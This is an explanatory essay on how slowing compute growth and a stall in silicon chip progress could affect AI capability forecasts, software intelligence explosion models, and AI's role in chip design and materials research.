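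Epoch AI thinks the growth in training compute and training costs will probably continue through 2030. OpenAI projected in 2025 that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. Growth will likely slow markedly between those dates, though spending could still grow much faster than 10 percent a year afterward. By the estimates of the CMOS limit, silicon will probably still be improving then. This order is unfortunate because a stall in chip progress in the late 2030s would come when AI depended on better chips much more than it does now.

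### A forecast with slower growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculated how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. They used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected compute limits to slow this growth somewhat and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

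Whitfill and colleagues made two assumptions. The time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$, and algorithms improve only through the compute that developers spend on experiments, $E$:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\beta$ means that improvements get harder to find. Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to $E^\lambda/A^\beta$. For that rate to stay constant, $A$ must grow at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of $E$. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, then

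$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{compute}}$$

where $g$ stands for a growth rate and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the theory requires. The estimated $\gamma$ was 0.454, so ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the horizon. But most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened a little among the largest models.

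Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. In this forecast, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If they have to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 50, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens in the slow period. A one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability is delayed by only two years, but that delay grows to seven years if the benefit of extra compute shrinks with scale, as the flattening suggests it might.

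All these delays come from slower growth in spending, since the forecast assumes that chips keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate. If chips stopped improving, the delays would be longer. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so each doubling of the horizon took about one doubling of compute. If chips stopped improving today and spending kept growing at its current rate, the horizon would double every ten or eleven months instead of every seven. If spending grew 10 percent a year, the horizon would double every 17 months with improving chips and every seven years without them.

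Strict proportionality may be too pessimistic. METR's later measurements, used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), show the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Training compute growth didn't speed up to match. Developers may have put more compute into experiments, or found methods that raise the horizon with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI researchers could not replace experiments. They acknowledge this, and say that their forecast would hold only until such a takeoff began.

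### A singularity limited by software

*Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a conference paper by Shulman and Sandberg (2010), examined the argument that cheap hardware with the power of a brain would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Anders Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), questions that inference. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence hadn't improved in proportion. He suggested that the limit might be rare insights that come one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't do what a thousand could do in ten.

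If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can afford to run it. It will use most of the available computing power, leaving little for extra copies, so the intelligence explosion will at first go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, and once they succeed, they can immediately run many copies of the AI or a much faster one. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". He concluded that the singularity should be gradual if it comes early and sudden if it comes late.

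If hardware is the limit, a chip stall postpones the first human-level AI and slows the explosion that follows. If software is the limit, a stall need not change the starting date, but it shrinks the overhang. Suppose researchers find the right program 20 years after hardware becomes good enough to run it. If price-performance doubles every two years in the meantime, they can run about 1,000 copies for what one would have cost at the start. If chips stall after six years, they can run only eight for the same money.

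Present AI fits neither case neatly. Developers buy as much computing power as they can get, which suggests that hardware is the limit. But training a model takes far more computation than using it, so a developer that has just finished training can run many copies on the same hardware. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each word fragment it writes. At ten fragments a second, the same amount of computation could run almost 800,000 copies for a year. The real number would be several times lower, because chips are less efficient at running a model than at training one. Even so, an AI that the available hardware could barely train could start with a large overhang, which weakens Sandberg's link between an early singularity and a gradual one.

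### Do better methods need ever more experiments?

The modern version of a software-limited singularity is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without any new hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They thought researchers could get around two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model and the cost of experiments. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years.

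The main objection is that AI research is experimental. A million automated researchers can propose a million ideas, but they still need chips to find out which ones work. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts this objection into a standard economic formula. If $K$ is compute and $L$ is research labour, both set to 1 today, the speed of progress is

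$$Y = \left[\tfrac12K^\rho+\tfrac12L^\rho\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ measures how well labour can replace compute. If $\rho$ is negative, adding researchers alone can raise the speed of progress to at most $2^{-1/\rho}$ times today's. Economists often give the elasticity of substitution instead, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent.

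| $\rho$ | Elasticity $\sigma$ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | No limit |

An economic estimate for US manufacturing corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4, which would limit software progress to six times its current speed. Forethought defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, an explosion would require progress about ten times as fast as now, so a $\rho$ of −0.4 would prevent it.

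Forethought thinks the manufacturing figure is a poor guide. It comes from modest changes in the number of workers, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour many thousands of times and make the researchers smarter. An AI laboratory can also replace full-scale runs with small trials, which a washing-machine factory can't do. More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips. Forethought's best guess is a $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0, and it gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion despite limited compute. With $\rho$ in that range, the shortage of chips hardly matters at first but becomes severe once labour has grown about 100,000-fold. A stall in chip progress would then affect how far the explosion went more than whether it started.

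A sceptic can answer that small experiments aren't enough, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments that can be run near the size of the largest models, since those models grow to use whatever compute is available. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that experiments near that size aren't strictly necessary. But the number of researchers also grew rapidly over those years, and their extra work may have partly compensated for having fewer large experiments.

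Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. Computation has become much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have moved strongly toward compute. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and fitted

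$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ the number of employees, $w$ their wage and $r$ the price of compute. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily and chips wouldn't stop an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, which adds the term $(1-\sigma)\ln K_{\text{train}}$ for training compute. Their estimate of the elasticity $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. When the elasticity is below 1, an intelligence explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion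 without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The second estimate is weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This assumption puts training compute on both sides of their equation and makes the number of large experiments constant, so we can't learn anything about that number from the companies' use of compute. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also shaky, because it relies on four companies and partly guessed wages, and because wages and hiring influence each other. Neither result is strong enough to justify a large change of view.

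In the newest work, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is too weak to sustain itself, though they see signs that it is getting stronger. They use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the best models' score by about 4.5 points. Since coding agents arrived, each point has made AI research roughly 9 percent more productive, so a doubling of efficiency increases research effort about 1.5-fold. They assume that research effort has to double to produce the next doubling of efficiency, which would require a productivity gain of about 15 percent per point.

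This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year. If efficiency grew tenfold each year instead, a doubling of effort would produce about 2.1 doublings of efficiency, and the same 9 percent would be more than enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, in which case each doubling of effort would produce fewer doublings of efficiency. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

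Tadepalli reached a similarly uncertain result with a different model. He finds that an intelligence explosion requires fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it can do with a given number of chips. The share of tasks probably grows fast enough, but the amount of research per chip is borderline, with each doubling of research effort yielding about 1.07 doublings of efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the 49 percent figure should be lower if either is a serious constraint.

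AI companies could answer much of this question themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

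## Could AI shorten the move to new hardware?

AI could shorten a change of computing technology by speeding up the research, but it can do much less to speed up making chips, testing them and building factories. In the most extreme version of the argument, computers become infinitely fast four years after AI systems take over chip research. If each round of research is followed by half a year of manufacturing, computers never become infinitely fast, though their speed still grows very quickly. So far, AI has mostly helped to improve silicon chips.

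### Infinite speed in four years

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity. He credits the idea to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, and quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are themselves programs, they think twice as fast on the new machines and finish the next two years of work in one year. The round after that takes six months, and the total is

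$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=4 \text{ years}$$

Computer speed would double infinitely many times within those four years. This growth follows a form of the equation $dx/dt=kx^2$, because faster computers speed up the researchers, who improve computers by a constant percentage for each year of their own thinking time. If the researchers could move to better machines continuously instead of waiting for each full doubling, speed would become infinite even sooner, after $2/\ln 2\approx2.9$ years. Kurzweil's simpler model gave only exponential growth, because it made new knowledge proportional to computing power.

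Hutter expected the laws of physics to keep computers from improving infinitely, but thought they could improve enormously before reaching physical limits. He also noted that machines in real factories would still have to make the hardware.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the argument on the Extropians mailing list, writing that computer power is not the same as smartness (Hanson, 1996). Leitl (1996) replied the next day that chips would reach the limits of lithography and people would then have to wait for nanotechnology. Leitl's reply is an early version of the setback prediction, since AIs that do research can't run on faster machines until someone can make them.

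Yudkowsky (1998) soon disowned the argument as a forecast, saying in an email that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". Nothing justified the assumption that the doublings would continue forever, each taking the same amount of work. He still considered the scenario pessimistic in one way, because it counted gains in speed but not in intelligence.

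Human engineers already use computers to design better computers without causing an intelligence explosion. *Sustained Strong Recursion* asks how much Intel would slow down if its engineers had only computers from 1998, and rejects the idea that progress would fall back to its 1998 level. A faster computer speeds up the engineers' calculations but not their thinking. AIs doing the same research would think faster on faster chips, but they would still have to wait for the chips to be made.

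### A half-year that doesn't shrink

Suppose each round also needs half a year to make and test the new chips, and that this time stays the same however fast the researchers think. Round $n$ then takes $2^{2-n}+\tfrac12$ years, and the first $n$ rounds together take

$$t_n=4\left(1-2^{-n}\right)+\frac n2$$

years.

| Round | Research time | Whole round | Time since the start | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
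| 1 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.5 years | 4 years | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 8 times |
| 4 | 3 months | 9 months | 5.8 years | 16 times |
| 10 | 1.4 days | About 6 months | 9 years | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 2 minutes | About 6 months | 14 years | 1 million times |

The research time still adds up to four years, but manufacturing adds another half-year in every round, so the total has no limit. Computers therefore never become infinitely fast, but their speed eventually quadruples every year. Human researchers with the same half-year of manufacturing would need 2.5 years for each doubling and would make computers only about 50 times faster in 14 years.

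The result changes if each round needs more time for physical work. If every doubling required a new factory that took two years to build, the rounds would shrink from four years to two and no further. AI could then at most double the rate of growth.

The researchers might also make a bigger improvement in each round. By the twentieth round they finish in two minutes and then wait six months, so they have time to attempt much more than a doubling. How much more depends on how much progress they can make without seeing how the previous chips performed. Even if each round made computers a hundred times faster, they would not reach infinite speed in a finite time.

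Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a similar ceiling in a more general model. He defines a reproduction number for improvements, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

$$\mathcal R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If $\mathcal R$ is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones later. But if each development cycle takes a time $\tau$, the effect of that improvement can't grow faster than

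$$\frac{\ln\mathcal R}{\tau}$$

per year, however much research effort is available. With $\mathcal R=2$ and a cycle of half a year, it doubles every six months, which matches the later rounds in the table.

Burtsev also shows that the acceleration can end by itself, because $\sigma$ rises as a line of research approaches its limit, until $\mathcal R$ falls below 1. He is writing about AI research, but the same reasoning applies to silicon. AI systems that had been speeding up silicon research would lose much of their effect near the CMOS limit unless a successor technology offered more room for improvement.

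### Design, wafers and factories

Manufacturing an advanced chip can take about half a year. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said in 2021 that a wafer spends about 12 weeks in the factory on average, and 14 to 20 weeks if the process is advanced. Packaging and testing can take another six weeks. The wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence, so adding workers doesn't speed this up much.

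Designing a chip takes longer than manufacturing it, two to three years by Hooker's figures, and AI could shorten design much more. If design takes 2.5 years and manufacturing takes half a year, an AI that designed chips ten times as fast would cut the total from three years to nine months, and instant design would cut it to six months.

New chip factories take about two years to build. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that factories built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production. The American average for the 2010s was 918 days. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024.

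Companies can build a factory while engineers are still designing the chips for it. If construction takes two years and design takes 2.5, the first chips arrive after three years. AI that made design instant but sped up nothing else would save only six months.

A successor to silicon also needs a new manufacturing process, and engineers develop one largely by trial and error. They run test wafers, find out why some transistors fail, change the recipe and try again. Twenty consecutive trials of three months each would take five years, even if the engineers interpreted the results instantly. AI could shorten this by choosing better experiments or by replacing some of them with simulations. If eight trials were enough, the work would take two years. Engineers can also test a few steps of the process separately, which is faster than making complete chips.

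In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why more researchers wouldn't solve the problem. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them joined it, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. They lack the technology to do these steps in parallel, such as an accurate simulator of the production line.

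If that technology improves as quickly as research effort grows, Trammell finds that waiting for tests doesn't prevent an explosion. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may be slower or not happen at all, leaving only faster exponential growth. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the bigger obstacle, but that automation could reverse this. Nobody knows how quickly simulators for new chip materials will improve, and those simulators need experimental data to be accurate.

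Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, similarly conclude in *From AGI to ASI* that work requiring physical manipulation, such as making better AI chips, "cannot be sped up arbitrarily" and will dampen self-improvement.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the ways AI could increase its own computing resources. These feedback loops differ mainly in how long each improvement takes to produce better AI.

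| Loop | What AI improves | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Methods that run on existing chips | Training and testing models, which takes weeks or months |
| Chip technology | The performance of each chip | Designing and making new chips, which takes months at best |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Building factories, which takes years |

Hutter had already distinguished the two hardware loops. An inward explosion, in his terms, turns a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient computers, while an outward explosion turns more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency.

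Forethought estimates that the three loops together could raise effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before they reach physical limits. By the central estimate, the energy efficiency of CMOS can improve by only another 2.3 orders of magnitude. Nearly all of the growth Forethought considers possible must therefore come from better algorithms, far more chips and energy, or technologies beyond CMOS.

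Forethought argues that the hardware loops could still cause an explosion even if software alone isn't enough. That explosion would start more gradually because factories are slow to build, but it could later become very fast.

A halt in silicon's progress would interrupt only the chip-technology loop. If AI-controlled robots built factories more cheaply, each chip would cost less, so price-performance would keep rising and companies could buy more chips, even though the transistors were no better. But each calculation would still use as much electricity, so the number of power stations would have to grow with the number of chips.

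The loops can also strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one area of research helps others and how higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

This shows that the hardware loops might need only a little automation if software is improving quickly. Six years is much less convincing as a forecast, because only about three factories could be built one after another in that time. An infinite result is also impossible if every improvement has to pass through a step of fixed length, as the half-year example shows.

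### What AI has done for hardware so far

**Chip layout** is the best-known example. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) described a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's large memory blocks. It places one block at a time and learns from a score based on the length and crowding of the wires. The paper reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who often need months.

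Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tried to reproduce the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing generally did better. Simulated annealing is a much older technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Google's paper left out information needed to check its claims.

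Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had skipped the advance training on other chips that the method requires, and had given the system far less computing power than Google had. They also reported that Google had used AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs. In the latest, the blocks AlphaChip laid out had wires 6.2 percent shorter than those in the human engineers' versions.

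Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it is useful, but doesn't show that it beats the best conventional software. The gain is also modest. If half of a chip's energy goes into charging wires, shortening them by 6.2 percent saves about 3 percent of the energy, and only in the blocks that AlphaChip laid out. AlphaChip improves silicon chips and could also lay out chips made from a new kind of switch, but it doesn't help anyone make the switches themselves.

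**Circuit design** has produced a smaller result. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked without them. But the standard design software would have removed the same bits later, so AlphaEvolve may not have improved the finished chip.

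AlphaEvolve did more to improve the use of existing chips, which is part of the software loop. It sped up an important part of the training software for Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which shortened training by 1 percent. It also found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity.

**Materials research** is the most relevant field to a successor to current hardware. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable crystals, including about 52,000 layered compounds resembling graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Researchers at A-Lab, a laboratory at Berkeley run by robots, then reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the compounds was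 new. They argued that in many cases the laboratory had made a known material and misidentified it.

Correctly predicting new crystals would address only the first step, finding materials. Engineers already have promising two-dimensional materials, and a longer list of crystals doesn't solve the problems of manufacturing with them. A robotic laboratory could help more by testing recipes day and night, if it measured the results reliably.

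AI's strengths in 2026 also suit silicon design better than process development. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but often failed at complex debugging. A computer can score a chip layout in seconds. Finding out why a thin film cracks is more like debugging, and each attempt takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while progress in messier fields stays slow.

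### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues multiplied three numbers to test whether the software loop could sustain its own acceleration, and judged it too weak. The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and the third is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. The loop sustains its acceleration if the product is above 1.

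They set the first number at 1 and the third at 6.5. The second is the 9 percent gain in research productivity per point on Epoch AI's index. It is based on an estimate by Anthropic's engineers that Claude had made them four times as productive while the models gained 16 points ($4^{1/16}\approx1.09$). The product of the three numbers is about 0.56.

A loop of this strength can't keep accelerating by itself, but if research inputs keep growing steadily, it eventually makes algorithmic efficiency grow $1/(1-0.56)\approx2.3$ times as fast as it would without the feedback. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the product falls to 0.28 and growth is only about 1.4 times as fast.

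METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, is more cautious about the future. It calls the calibration "very loose" and says an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

The calibration leaves out hardware research, but the history of chips gives a rough idea of its return. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort therefore grew by about 7 percent a year, while transistor density grew by about 35 percent (both compounded continuously). Dividing the second rate by the first gives a return of about 5, whereas Cunningham and colleagues assume a return of 1 for algorithms.

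That return has probably fallen sharply. If density now rises 20 percent every three years, as TSMC's targets for its A14 process suggest, it grows by about 6 percent a year. With research effort still growing at its old pace, the return is about 0.9. The comparison is rough, because the formula assumes steady growth and density is only one measure of a chip, but it suggests that extra AI research would now produce much less progress in silicon transistors than it would have in the 1990s.

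A successor at the beginning of its S-curve might offer a higher return, since its engineers would still have large, easy improvements to find. AI may therefore help a new technology more than an old one, once AI researchers can run enough physical experiments.

### When AI speeds up silicon too

In the earlier example, a successor starts three doublings behind silicon and needs two years for each, so computing stops improving for six years while it catches up. If each doubling consists of 18 months of research and six months of manufacturing, AI that does the research ten times as fast cuts the pause to about two years. If the successor first needs a new factory that takes two years to build, and AI doesn't speed up construction, the pause falls from eight years to about four.

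But AI would probably speed up silicon research as well, so silicon would reach its limit sooner. Suppose, without this speedup, silicon would stop improving in 2038 and a successor would be ready in 2041. If AI doubles the pace of research on both from 2027, silicon stops improving in mid-2032 and the successor is ready in 2034, which shortens the gap from three years to 18 months.

If AI speeds up only silicon, the gap grows to eight and a half years. Computing is never behind where it would have been without AI, because it reaches silicon's limit early and the successor still arrives in 2041. But anyone who expected the faster growth to continue would see a much longer setback. So far, AI has mostly improved silicon chips and the software that runs on them, which fits this second case better.
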